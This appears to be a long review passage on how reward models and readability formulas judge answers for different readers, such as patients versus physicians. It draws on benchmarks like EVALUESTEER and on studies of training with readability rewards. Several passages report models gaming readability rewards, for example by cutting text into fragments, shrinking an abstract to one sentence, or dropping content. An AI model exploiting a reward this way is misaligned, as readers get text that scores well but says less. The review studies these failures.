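| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
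| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The original profile | 80.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo also inferred the profiles, so real people's choices would probably be harder to summarise. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) predicts from a theoretical analysis that choices alone are not enough for a model to adapt to a kind of person not represented in its training data. It proposes adding the time each person took to choose, which can supply some of the missing information about how strong their preference was. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses only choices but has the model estimate how uncertain its conclusion is.

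### Scores that barely depend on the prompt

None of these methods helps if the score depends little on the prompt. Cai and colleagues' small reward models mostly kept the same preference when the prompt was missing or unrelated. Xu, Dong and colleagues found something similar in mathematics (*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, 2025). A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. The researchers then repeated the selection with the problem removed or replaced by a different one. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over four test sets.

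| What the reward model saw | Qwen 7B, best of 16 | Llama 1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection by a reward model | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Problem and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with the wrong problem | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Removing the problem lowered the Qwen system's score by only 0.4 points, though selection had added only 2.1. Selection added more with Llama, and about 70 per cent of that gain survived without the problem. Supplying the wrong problem lowered scores much more than removing it, so these reward models do use the problem when they have it. Selection probably still helps without it because a worked solution usually repeats the relevant numbers and shows what the question was.

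This evidence only partly applies to whether reward models register the intended reader. The reward models were trained on solutions labeled correct or incorrect, not on preference pairs. A correct solution is correct no matter who asked for it, so removing the prompt does limited harm. An answer about thiazide diuretics shows what the question was about, but not whether a patient or a physician asked it. Without the prompt, a reward model could not identify which of the two answers about blood pressure was right for the reader.

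Conversely, a score can change greatly with the prompt while the order of the responses stays the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) demonstrate this in *Poolwise*, a study of how developers select training data. They had six reward models score about 1,500 responses to 378 prompts and kept the top 30 per cent. Then they subtracted from each score the average for the other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it replaced between 23 and 50 per cent of the selected responses and made the selection less helpful according to human ratings. The part of the score that comes from the prompt therefore carries useful information, but it can't make a plain answer rank above a technical one.

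*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) tries to tie the score more closely to what the prompt asks for. The method assumes that if a response does what the prompt asks, it should be possible to work out the prompt from the response. The researchers trained a decoder to take features of a response and predict the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the text. They used 20,000 prompts, each with four responses from different sources so that quirks of style would tend to cancel out. The distance between the predicted and actual embeddings, s, is small when the response fits the prompt.

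They then added this distance to the usual training loss:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−(r_chosen − r_rejected + k(s_chosen − s_rejected)))))

In theory, the trained model's score becomes the ordinary score minus k × s, where k sets the strength of the effect, so a response that strays from the prompt loses points. Because s is a squared distance, expanding it gives a term that multiplies the predicted embedding by the prompt's actual one. A reversal requires a joint term of this kind.

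With a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent. The researchers also tested pairs of lengthened versions of the same good response, in which one version drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary reward model scored the on-topic version higher in 50 per cent of cases, and the new model did so in 64 per cent. Safety scores fell from 89.7 to 88.2 per cent, because a refusal can look like a failure to address the prompt.

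Staying on topic is much easier than suiting a reader. "Explain high blood pressure to a child" and "Explain high blood pressure to a physician" differ by one word, so their embeddings may be close. If so, changing the reader would barely change the added term. Lu and colleagues didn't test prompts that differ only in the reader, and their decoder did no better than chance at telling chosen responses from rejected ones.

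## Readers who state their preferred reading difficulty, in EVALUESTEER

When a user states a preference for simple words and short sentences, a reward model has less to infer. *EVALUESTEER*, a benchmark released in October 2025, tests whether reward models act on such statements. It presents the same pairs of answers with different user profiles that state whether the user prefers easy or difficult text. It covers only stated preferences, not comprehension.

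### How the benchmark works

Each profile combines a real person's values with invented style preferences. The values come from a respondent to the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. The researchers turned that person's answers into about 200 statements, such as "God is not important in my life". Four lines specify whether the user prefers long or short answers, difficult or easy text, a confident or tentative manner, and a warm or cold tone. Combining 18 respondents with all 16 possible sets of style preferences gives 288 users.

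The researchers chose 24 questions that people had asked chatbots, including "Should I believe in God?" GPT-4o wrote two answers to each question, with opposing stances. It then rewrote every answer in two contrasting versions for each aspect of style, such as one easy to read and one difficult.

There are six pairs of answers for each question and style. In four of them, the answers take opposing stances, and the right choice is normally the answer that matches the user's values. In the other two, both answers take the same stance, and the right choice is the one in the user's preferred style. With 288 users, 24 questions and four styles, there are 165,888 comparisons, but they reuse the same 576 pairs. Only 48 of these pairs set an easy version against a difficult version of the same answer, so the results for reading difficulty are less certain than the total suggests. Those 48 pairs are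 preference reversals, since half of the users want easy text and half want difficult text.

Even the easy versions are fairly hard, averaging grade 10.8 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, well above the sixth-grade level recommended for patients. The difficult versions average 21.9, which is harder than most academic writing. The benchmark can test whether a model distinguishes ordinary prose from very dense prose, but it has no text easy enough for readers who struggle with ordinary prose.

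Reading difficulty also overlaps with length. The instructions for rewriting answers to be easier or harder required GPT-4o to keep fluency, confidence and sentiment constant, but didn't mention length. The instructions for the long versions called for complex sentences, which average 28 words, compared with 13 in the short versions. A model that appears to favour difficult text may partly be favouring long text, and vice versa.

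### Default preferences

EVALUESTEER tested four LLM judges (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and two dedicated reward models from Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Without a profile, five of the six leaned towards longer answers, while Gemini preferred shorter ones. The models also tended to choose colder and more difficult text, although the paper is inconsistent about how widespread this was. Its results section attributes the preference for difficult text to the models in general, but its discussion describes it as significant only for some.

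This differs from the jargon experiment, where reward models chose the version with jargon about half the time. The overlap with length may partly explain the difference. *EVALUESTEER* also has no human ratings of the same pairs, so it can't show whether the models' defaults differ from what most people would choose.

A reward model's default preference makes it harder for a user's profile to change which version of a text scores higher. Suppose a model scores difficult text 0.5 points higher by default, and a profile moves that gap by 0.3 in the direction the user wants. The gap is then 0.8 for a user who wants difficult text and 0.2 for one who wants easy text. The profile has changed the scores, but the difficult version still scores higher for both users. The easy version would score higher for the second user only if the profile moved the gap by more than 0.5.

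### What the profile changed

The next table shows the percentage of correct choices over all six kinds of pair. "Values first" and "style first" mean that the prompt also included an instruction about which to prioritise. The LLM judges' figures come from the pairs that varied reading difficulty. Skywork's are typical figures across groups of users and cover all four styles.

| Model | Style preferences only | Full profile, no priority | Full profile, values first | Full profile, style first |
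|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 71 | 71 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 61 | 66 | 67 | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 61 | 60 | 63 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 60 | 63 | 62 | 63 |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 57 | 56 | 59 |

These figures are weak evidence about reading difficulty in particular. For all four LLM judges, the published results for reading difficulty match those for length and confidence to within about 0.01 points. For example, GPT-4.1-Mini scores 60.60 on all three when it is given only the style preferences. Different texts would be very unlikely to produce such close agreement, so the rows may contain an average or an error.

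The scores in the first column also look worse than they are. Stance normally decides four of the six pairs, and a model that sees only style preferences has no way of knowing the user's stance. If it guesses on those four and gets the other two right every time, it will score

(2 × 100 + 4 × 50) / 6 ≈ 67 per cent

On the same assumption, the scores of 58 and 60 per cent for Skywork's models correspond to about 74 and 80 per cent on the pairs that style decides. These estimates are rough because guessing may not give exactly 50 per cent. The best model scored 42 per cent without any profile, although the researchers had expected chance performance, and the paper doesn't explain the shortfall.

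Better evidence that dedicated reward models use stated style preferences comes from pairs in which one answer matches the user's values but not their preferred style, and the other matches the style but not the values. When the prompt didn't say which mattered more, all six models chose the preferred style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The gap was largest for Skywork's Qwen-based model, at 47 points, which means it chose the preferred style in about 73 per cent of cases. A fixed preference for one style would match only half of the users, so the model must have used the profile. These choices count as wrong because the benchmark's rules put values ahead of style, so overall accuracy understates how much the models responded to style.

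EVALUESTEER also tested whether the long list of values had obscured the relevant one, by cutting the profile to four value statements, at least one of them relevant, and four style statements. The models still favoured style. This is likely because a model can match a preference for "simple language" directly to the wording of an answer, but has to infer which answer about God or abortion fits a person's beliefs. Written reasoning improved GPT-4.1-Mini's score by 5 to 6 points when values mattered, but didn't help when the model saw only style preferences.

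### How much the 99 per cent means

The best accuracy with the full profile was about 75 per cent, but accuracy was over 99 per cent when a model received only the statements relevant to the pair. The researchers conclude that current reward models have trouble finding and applying the relevant part of a profile.

The higher figure is partly a result of how the researchers filtered the data. They kept a question and its answers only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly every time when given just the relevant statements. This removed items that GPT-4.1 couldn't answer reliably, including those on which people might have disagreed about which answer fitted the user. The figure would be lower on an unfiltered set, by an unknown amount.

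The items were the same in both conditions, so the filter doesn't by itself explain the drop to 75 per cent, but the models may have differed. GPT-4.1 did the filtering, and the six models tested include only its smaller version, GPT-4.1-Mini. The detailed results don't show how Skywork's models perform with only the relevant statements, so some of their 40-point shortfall could come from weaker judgement of the answers rather than from the length of the profile.

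Finding the relevant preference in the profile is also a much smaller problem for reading difficulty than the overall gap suggests. The profile has about 200 statements about values but only one about difficulty, in a separate list of four style preferences. A developer who wants a model to use that preference can put it in the prompt without the rest of the profile.

### Profiles made from a person's history

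Most users never state their preferences this explicitly. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses people's earlier questions as the profile. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a personal rubric, a list of about five things that the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. Human annotators rated how well each answer followed the rubric, from 1 to 5. The answers written to follow it averaged between 4.8 and 4.9, and those written to avoid it averaged about 1.5.

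In the main test, where the models saw no information about the user, the highest accuracy was 75.94 per cent, by Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions. Dedicated reward models did about as well as most LLM judges. InternLM2-7B, for example, scored between 66 and 75 per cent on the three topics, and GPT-5.1 scored between 65 and 71.

They could do this because personal wishes often match general good sense. In one case, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to a supervisor. The chosen answer gave that advice, while the rejected one focused on technical matters. Many people would prefer the chosen answer no matter who asked. The annotators also rated the rejected answers less helpful (4.3 to 4.6) than the chosen ones (4.9 to 5.0), so the pairs differ somewhat in general quality.

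Ma and colleagues' own check only partly supports their claim that models can't rely on superficial style to choose between the answers. A simple classifier trained on similar pairs, using only the frequencies of 150 common grammatical words, was right 61 to 65 per cent of the time. But reward models' choices held up under paraphrasing, which suggests that they depend mostly on content.

Average accuracy fell when the researchers added the ten most relevant items from each user's history to the models' input. They then trained a separate model to predict the user's rubric from the history. Giving the reward models this predicted rubric restored the lost accuracy and often improved on it. With the true rubric, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8 and 99.1 per cent. Those scores, too, are high partly because Gemini 3 Flash had written the answers to follow or avoid the same rubric.

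Models that the researchers trained for personalisation didn't use the history reliably either. They tried five training methods on two base models and tested each combination on three topics. A summary of the user improved accuracy in 12 of 15 cases with Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 5 of 15 with Llama 3.2 3B. The highest score in this experiment, 71.2 per cent, came from a Bradley-Terry model without the summary. The paper's description implies that some of the models without the summary still received other information about the user, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the summary's effect.

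Each pair in this benchmark belongs to one user, and the rejected answer is never the right one for another user, as it can be in *EVALUESTEER*. A model can therefore score well above chance without using the profile, and many did.

Ma and colleagues also report that their benchmark predicts a reward model's practical usefulness better than two earlier benchmarks do. They used six dedicated reward models to select the best of 16 answers and to train a small language model. The rank correlation with benchmark scores was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training, which is weak evidence with only six models. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest benchmark scores of the six but came second in both uses.

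### An argument that scores shouldn't depend on the user

Both benchmarks assume that a reward model should take the user into account. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, disagree. They hold that a response should receive the same score whoever the user is:

r(x, A, user 1) = r(x, A, user 2)

They draw an analogy with teaching. Good teachers adapt to an anxious student, but an assessor shouldn't mark the teaching down because the student is struggling. They argue that a reward model that penalises answers to vulnerable people could lead developers to train chatbots that serve those people badly, without intending to.

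GPT-4o answered 77 opinion questions and 50 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to lie to protect a friend's feelings, without knowing anything about the user. Three dedicated reward models then each scored every answer seven times, once with no user profile and once with each of six psychological profiles. The profiles were based on Reddit posts and described personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk, but not reading ability.

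The scores changed considerably, some rising and others falling. The table shows the change from the score without a profile, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Profile | ArmoRM | DeBERTa-RM | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed and vulnerable | +0.76 | −1.08 | −1.12 |
| Self-actualised | +0.77 | −0.91 | −1.09 |
| Nonconformist and sceptical | +0.71 | −0.89 | −1.07 |
| Risk-seeking and detached | +0.61 | −1.16 | −1.12 |
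| Supportive and conventional | +0.58 | −0.90 | −1.02 |
| Driven and assertive | +0.31 | −1.11 | −1.02 |

ArmoRM raised the score for all six user profiles, and Skywork's model lowered it for all six. Harry and colleagues emphasise that ArmoRM favours distressed users while Skywork's model penalises them, but Skywork's model lowered the score by almost the same amount for a distressed user and a driven one. Most of its change therefore seems to come from adding any profile to the prompt. Irrelevant text might have had a similar effect, but the study didn't include that control. Only ArmoRM's score change differed much between the two users.

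### One answer's score and the order of two answers

The study measured how the score of a single answer shifts and did not have a model rank two answers. An answer's score can change with the prompt while the order of the answers stays the same, so the study can't show whether the profile changed which answer the model scored higher.

Three imaginary reward models illustrate the difference. Each scores the plain answer about high blood pressure (A) and the technical one (B), once for a patient and once for a physician.

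| Reward model | Patient: A | Patient: B | Physician: A | Physician: B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts every score | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | A for both |
| Responds to fit | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | A for the patient, B for the physician |
| Ignores the user | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | A for both |

A's score changes most in the first row, but only the second model picks the better answer for the physician. Two models' scores could also shift in opposite directions, as those of ArmoRM and Skywork's model did, even if both models still ranked every pair of answers the same way.

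The third model obeys the rule that Harry and colleagues propose. If no answer's score changes with the user, A wins for everyone. This conflicts with another of their aims, that chatbots adapt their answers to the user, because a chatbot trained on such a score would not score higher by adapting. They also designed the 50 dilemmas so that the appropriate answer would depend on the user's psychology, so a single generic answer should suit some of the six users better than others. The profiles changed the scores more on the dilemmas than on the opinion questions, but without a second answer we can't tell whether any of that change was justified.

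Their concern about arbitrary shifts is still reasonable when developers compare scores across prompts. If a reward model lowers every score for distressed users, keeping only the highest-scoring 30 per cent of a dataset, as in the selection experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, would remove many of those users' conversations from the training data. A shift that applies equally to all answers has no effect on best-of-N, which compares answers to the same prompt. It also cancels out in the ideal end point of reinforcement learning, because training can change the chatbot's answers but not its users.

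A change in ranking isn't always justified either, because an answer with the wrong dose should lose to one with the right dose for every reader. It is harder to say whether the ranking should change with the reader's values. *EVALUESTEER* counts an answer about abortion as correct if it matches what the user already believes, and a chatbot trained on that standard might learn to tell people what they want to hear. Reading difficulty raises this problem much less, because the easy and difficult versions are meant to say the same thing.

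## Readability formulas as a measure and as a training reward

The Flesch-Kincaid formula, the source of the grade levels quoted so far, dates from 1975. It estimates how many years of American schooling a text demands:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A computer can calculate a readability score instantly, which makes the formula attractive both for checking whether a response suits its reader and for rewarding a language model during training.

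Consider this advice: "Hypertension frequently produces no symptoms, so patients should continue taking antihypertensive medication even when they feel well." It is one sentence with 17 words and 38 syllables, so its grade is

0.39 × 17 + 11.8 × (38 / 17) − 15.59 ≈ 17.4

which is postgraduate level. A rewrite for patients could be: "High blood pressure often has no symptoms. Keep taking your tablets when you feel well." Its grade is 3.1.

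The grade also falls, to 12.4, if we only cut the original into pieces: "Hypertension frequently produces no symptoms. So patients should continue. Taking antihypertensive medication. Even when they feel well." The words and their order are the same, but the text is slightly harder to follow because the second sentence ends before the reader learns what patients should continue doing.

| Version | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
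|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.0 | 2.24 | 17.4 |
| Original cut into fragments | 4.25 | 2.24 | 12.4 |
| Rewrite | 7.5 | 1.33 | 3.1 |

The formula has no term for meaning either. Changing "Keep" to "Stop" in the rewrite makes the advice dangerous but leaves the grade at 3.1.

The Simple Measure of Gobbledygook (SMOG), another formula common in health research, uses the number of sentences and the number of words with three or more syllables. It therefore counts "continue" (three syllables) and "antihypertensive" (six) the same. Cutting a text into fragments lowers its SMOG grade too, because the same long words are spread over more sentences.

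### Agreement with human judgements

Researchers studying plain-language summaries of science rely heavily on readability formulas. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) surveyed 18 papers on the task from 2013 to 2025 and found that Flesch-Kincaid was the most popular measure of readability. Only four of the papers used a language model as a judge. Flesch-Kincaid was also an official measure in BioLaySumm, a biomedical summarising competition that had 53 participants in 2024.

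Cachola and colleagues then compared eight formulas, not including SMOG, with human ratings of 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. Experts wrote some of the summaries and GPT-3 wrote some, and people rated them from 1 to 5 for reading ease. In the table, 1 would mean perfect agreement with the average human rating and 0 would mean no agreement.

| Measure | Based on | Correlation with human ratings |
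|---|---|---|
| Dale-Chall | Word familiarity | 0.37 |
| Coleman-Liau | Letters per word, sentence length | 0.36 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | Syllables per word, sentence length | 0.29 |
| Gunning Fog | Long words, sentence length | 0.21 |
| Flesch-Kincaid | Syllables per word, sentence length | 0.16 |
| Spache | Word familiarity | 0.13 |
| Automated Readability Index | Characters per word, sentence length | 0.10 |
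| Linsear Write | Easy and hard words, sentence length | −0.06 |
| Five language models | Prompted judgement | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Flesch Reading Ease and Flesch-Kincaid both use sentence length and syllables per word, but Flesch-Kincaid gives sentence length more relative weight. Its lower correlation suggests that sentence length predicted difficulty less well than syllables did in these summaries. But with only 60 summaries, the true correlation for Flesch-Kincaid could plausibly lie between −0.10 and 0.40, so the ranking of the formulas and this explanation for it are both uncertain.

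The language models' advantage is harder to attribute to chance, since even the weakest of the five did better than every formula. All five were open models from 2023 and 2024, and size made little difference. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest correlation with the human ratings, at 0.56, but Gemma 7B reached 0.54. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings, and the researchers reported the best of three prompts. The raters gave only their impressions and took no comprehension test.

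The formulas made some texts look harder than they were and others easier. One summary described a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, which it explained is "a very serious lung disease". People gave it 4.05 out of 5, but Flesch-Kincaid put it at college level (13.9) because the formula counts the long words and doesn't account for the explanation. A medical abstract about "GCDC" (glycochenodeoxycholic acid) scored at grade 10, though Llama 3.3 70B gave it the lowest possible score for readability. Cachola and colleagues note that Flesch-Kincaid favours acronyms because they look like short words.

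Such errors can change conclusions about whole collections of text. Among ten sets of scientific summaries, Flesch-Kincaid correctly ranked the set written for children as the easiest, but it ranked abstracts of computer-science papers as the second easiest, while Llama 3.3 70B ranked them as the hardest. The researchers recommend that people who evaluate plain-language summaries stop using Flesch-Kincaid and combine Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau with language models.

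The study prompted the language models to assume an adult reader from the general population. A developer could name a different reader in the prompt, which none of these formulas allows, but the study didn't test whether the scores would change appropriately.

### Hitting a requested grade

A formula should be more reliable for checking whether a model wrote at a requested grade level, because the request and the check use the same scale. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies in which chatbots simplified health information for patients. Nearly all set a target grade, and the table shows how often two of the models reached it.

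| Target grade | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Sixth | 3 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| Eighth | 2 of 3 | 2 of 6 |

Eighth grade should be an easier target than sixth, so GPT-4's poor result at eighth grade is probably due to differences in the studies' texts and prompts, or to chance. Gemini reached its targets in 83 per cent of attempts, Claude in 75 per cent and Bard in 20 per cent, but few studies tested them. All of these models are at least two years old.

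Lowering a text's reading grade didn't reliably make it understandable in experts' judgment. Four of the studies computed grades and also had experts judge whether the texts were understandable. Across the five models they tested, scores improved significantly on at least one formula in 24 of 25 analyses, but the experts judged the texts understandable in only 5 of 16. None of the 31 studies asked patients or other lay readers, and experts are poor judges of what lay readers can follow.

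Two evaluations published in 2026 show how much results depend on the task. In *Large Language Model Simplification of Open Access Pediatric Strabismus Literature*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 summarise 85 research articles about squints in children. The average Flesch-Kincaid grade fell from 15.8 to 7.8 and the SMOG grade from 14.4 to 7.7. Two specialists rated 81 of the summaries good for fidelity to the original and none poor. It is less clear whether the model hit its target, because the abstract gives the target as seventh grade or lower, which the average misses, while the prompt asked only for text that middle-school readers could understand. The spread of the grades implies that over 40 per cent of the summaries were above grade 8.

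*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve the Readability* (Miftaroski, Zowalla and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains with 60 German web pages and four chatbots from 2024. The originals averaged 11.2 on a German formula that roughly corresponds to years of schooling, and the recommended level was 8. Microsoft Copilot did best, at 9.0, while Le Chat's versions averaged 11.7, slightly harder than the originals. The prompt named no grade and asked for simple language without any loss of content. DeepSeek, by contrast, could cut articles of about 2,800 words to about 700, and dropping difficult material is an easy way to lower a grade.

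When models write an answer from scratch, they may make it simpler than requested. In *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 533 health questions, with a target reading level of grade 6. Their results mostly show models writing below the target, although they say that models often wrote above it. On questions that asked for advice, 18 of the 25 models averaged below grade 6. GPT-4o averaged 4.3 and o4-mini 3.1, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the hardest to read, at 9.0.

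The researchers also asked four models to write at grade levels 6, 9, 12 and 15. The models generally wrote harder text when asked for a higher grade, but the text fell short of the target levels, especially the higher ones. The models were also poor at recognising text that the Flesch-Kincaid formula placed at high-school or college level. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the formula's grading, since it was used to determine the correct answers.

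### Rewarding closeness to a target

A reward that rises as a text gets easier would push every response towards the simplest possible wording. Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023), in *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, instead rewarded a model for coming close to a requested level. They used Flesch Reading Ease, which runs roughly from 0 to 100, with higher scores for easier text. If F is the summary's score and T the requested one, the reward is

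reward = e^(−(F − T)² / (2 × 10²))

An exact match earns a reward of 1, a miss of 10 points earns 0.61, and a miss of 20 points earns 0.14. Because the target T comes from the prompt, this reward can produce a preference reversal. If two summaries score 90 and 30, the first earns the higher reward when the target is 90, and the second does when the target is 30.

The researchers took a small model, Flan-T5-Large, that had already learned to summarise news articles at a stated readability level by imitating examples, and trained it further with the new reward. Human raters compared summaries for readability and informativeness. The researchers converted these choices into ratings that start at 25 and rise with wins and fall with losses. Each arrow in the table runs from the model before this training to the model after it.

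| Requested score | Flesch Reading Ease | Human rating: readability | Human rating: informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (age 11) | 67.6 → 77.8 | 33.4 → 34.7 | 21.2 → 7.9 |
| 70 (middle school) | 57.7 → 64.7 | 23.3 → 31.1 | 29.0 → 21.8 |
| 50 (high school) | 48.4 → 53.5 | 22.8 → 29.5 | 31.9 → 23.7 |
| 30 (college) | 41.1 → 43.8 | 25.4 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 26.1 |

At the two middle levels, people found the summaries easier to read but less informative. At the easiest level, the formula's score rose by 10 points, but people's readability rating barely changed and informativeness fell sharply. An automatic measure of factual consistency also fell, from 0.63 to 0.58. When asked for college-level text, the model ended up further from its target after training. The reward was meant to make summaries easier or harder as requested, but it made them easier at every level.

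Ribeiro and colleagues also tried a method that applies the formula as the model writes, without changing the model's weights. It looks ahead at likely continuations and favours words that lead towards the requested score. This method came closest to the targets, scoring 83.2 when the request was for 90. Yet raters found its summaries no more readable than those of the imitation-trained model, which scored only 67.6. Automatic ratings of coherence also fell, from 0.92 to 0.80.

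The paper warns that a reward based on readability alone can lead to degenerate text, and tests a reward that also measures overlap in meaning with the source article. Adding this measure hardly changed factual consistency in the reinforcement-learning experiments. *RAG-RLRC-LaySum at BioLaySumm* (2024) describes a competition system that adopted the idea of a target score for biomedical summaries.

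### Shorter sentences instead of simpler words

Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024), in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, encountered the fragment problem when they trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, to rewrite scientific abstracts for people without a college degree. Their first reward was the Automated Readability Index, which combines sentence length with characters per word. Training was unstable, and the model took shortcuts, sometimes reducing an entire abstract to one sentence. Even its better outputs kept many of the technical terms.

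The researchers then split the reward into two parts. One is the average frequency of the words in English Wikipedia, on a logarithmic scale, so that "big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3. The other is sentence length, which they weighted much less. The table compares the resulting models on 200 abstracts, and its last row shows the version that weighted sentence length most heavily. The original abstracts in the researchers' collection averaged grade 18.9.

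| Training | Grade on the index | Words per sentence | Word frequency (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 15.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 |
| Then rewarded with the index | 12.6 | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| Then rewarded for common words and short sentences | 12.5 | 17.7 | 12.4 |

The last two models reached almost the same grade in different ways, which a developer who looked only at the grade would have missed. The index-trained model mainly shortened its sentences. The other model used words about 1.6 times as common as the imitation-trained model's, which is closer to what a reader without a scientific background needs.

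The second reward has its own weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found that training collapsed within a few hundred steps if they gave sentence length too much weight. They warn that without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a model could earn a high reward by repeating a common word such as "is". They also stopped training before quality began to deteriorate, so the table shows each model near its best. Common words can also have technical meanings. In the physician's answer about high blood pressure, "primary" means that the condition has no identifiable cause.

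### Adding jargon and content to the reward

Qiu and colleagues added a penalty for medical terms. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using this reward:

reward = −(|grade − 6| + J + 50 × V)

J is the percentage of words that appear in a list of 2,058 medical terms, and V is 1 if the answer is trivial and 0 otherwise. If J is in percentage points, an answer at grade 9 with 4 per cent medical terms gets −7. The large penalty for trivial answers blocks the most obvious shortcut, saying almost nothing in very plain words.

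In the most effective version, training directed more of the reward to the medical terms. This lowered the average reading grade level by 41 per cent and the share of medical terms by 73 per cent, but the answers often became less informative. One model's answer about cholesterol drugs still named statins but merged the other classes, including fibrates and niacin, into one vague sentence. The penalty for trivial answers doesn't apply to an answer like this, and nothing else in the reward penalizes missing content.

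Qiu and colleagues measured what the answers had lost by having GPT-4o-mini use each one, with no other text, to answer a multiple-choice question. Accuracy often fell after training, especially for advice and factual questions, which shows that information had gone missing. The test doesn't show whether patients learned more or less from the simpler answers, because GPT-4o-mini can extract a fact from prose that a patient would give up on.

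The target of 6 is the same for every reader, so the reward cannot favour a technical answer for a physician. The penalty for medical terms also applies to every reader, as it did when Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models against jargon.

*Right at My Level* (2026) replaces the readability formula with a list that assigns words to levels of language proficiency. One part of the reward measures how much of a text's vocabulary is at or below the target reader's level, compared with the original text. Two other parts reward preserving the meaning and writing coherently. The list suits a stated reader better than a formula does, because the same word can be acceptable at one level and too hard at another. But the vocabulary score penalises only words above the target level, so a text for beginners would also get full marks on it when the target reader is advanced. That makes sense for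 simplification, but it doesn't reward a model for using the precise terms that a specialist expects.

### Where a formula is useful

Readability formulas are most useful for catching responses that plainly ignored a request. If a user asks for sixth-grade text and the response scores at grade 15, something has probably gone wrong. The formulas take almost no compute to run, and they can also flag a model whose answers become harder to read after an update. In both cases, a person or an LLM judge can then look at the text.

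Choosing between responses by how close they are to a target grade is riskier. Suppose a user asks for the advice about blood pressure at grade 12, and best-of-N selects the version closest to that grade. The fragments miss by 0.4 grades, the original by 5.4 and the clear rewrite by 8.9, so the fragments are selected. With reinforcement learning, a model could learn to exploit this automatic check by writing such fragments.

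A readability formula also needs a separate check on content. In *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), two senior medical students examined 345 plain-language summaries of clinical trials. GPT-4's summaries were 2.9 grades easier than the original abstracts, but 31 per cent contained at least one false addition. Alpaca, a weaker model that mostly copied from the abstracts, wrote summaries 0.6 grades harder than the originals, and only 7 per cent contained false additions. One of GPT-4's additions recommended morphine injections for a grandparent with arthritis, in short, simple words that would improve its readability grade.

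For a specialist, the right target grade is unclear. A physician needs a text that gives the drug classes and the exceptions without explaining what blood pressure is, and that text need not be at grade 17. A model could reach grade 17 by joining the patient's explanation into one very long sentence, which would still be useless to the physician.

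## What readers rate highly and what they understand

Preference data avoids some faults of readability formulas, because a person reads the text and judges it as a whole. But a patient who calls a leaflet clear may still not know whether to keep taking the tablets, and we would have to test the patient to find out. Several studies have collected both ratings and test scores, so we can check how well the two agree.

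### Equal ratings, unequal test scores

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took 50 abstracts of biomedical papers, each with a human-written plain-language summary. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract. Four of the prompts each asked for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the source), one asked for all four, and one set no particular goal. The readers were 150 online workers in the United States without medical training, three-quarters of whom had a university degree.

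A reader saw one version of a summary and answered three multiple-choice questions about why the researchers did the study, how they did it and what they found. The reader also rated the summary's simplicity and coherence from 1 to 5. The summary then disappeared, and the reader wrote down what they remembered. Finally, the reader compared the summary with the original abstract and rated how informative and faithful it was, and whether it gave the necessary background. The multiple-choice questions were the same for all seven versions. Llama 3 wrote them, to avoid any bias GPT-4 might have towards its own text.

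None of GPT-4's summaries scored significantly higher than the human-written ones on any quality, and only GPT-4's summaries meant to be informative scored significantly lower, on background alone. Yet people who read the human-written summaries answered significantly more questions correctly. The paper shows the size of this gap only in a chart. The amount readers recalled did not differ significantly, although the paper's discussion cites recall as further evidence for the human-written summaries.

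Readability formulas gave the opposite result from the test, scoring all six GPT-4 versions as easier to read than the human-written summaries. A developer who relied on the formulas would have picked the summaries that readers understood less well. The ratings would have provided almost no basis for choosing.

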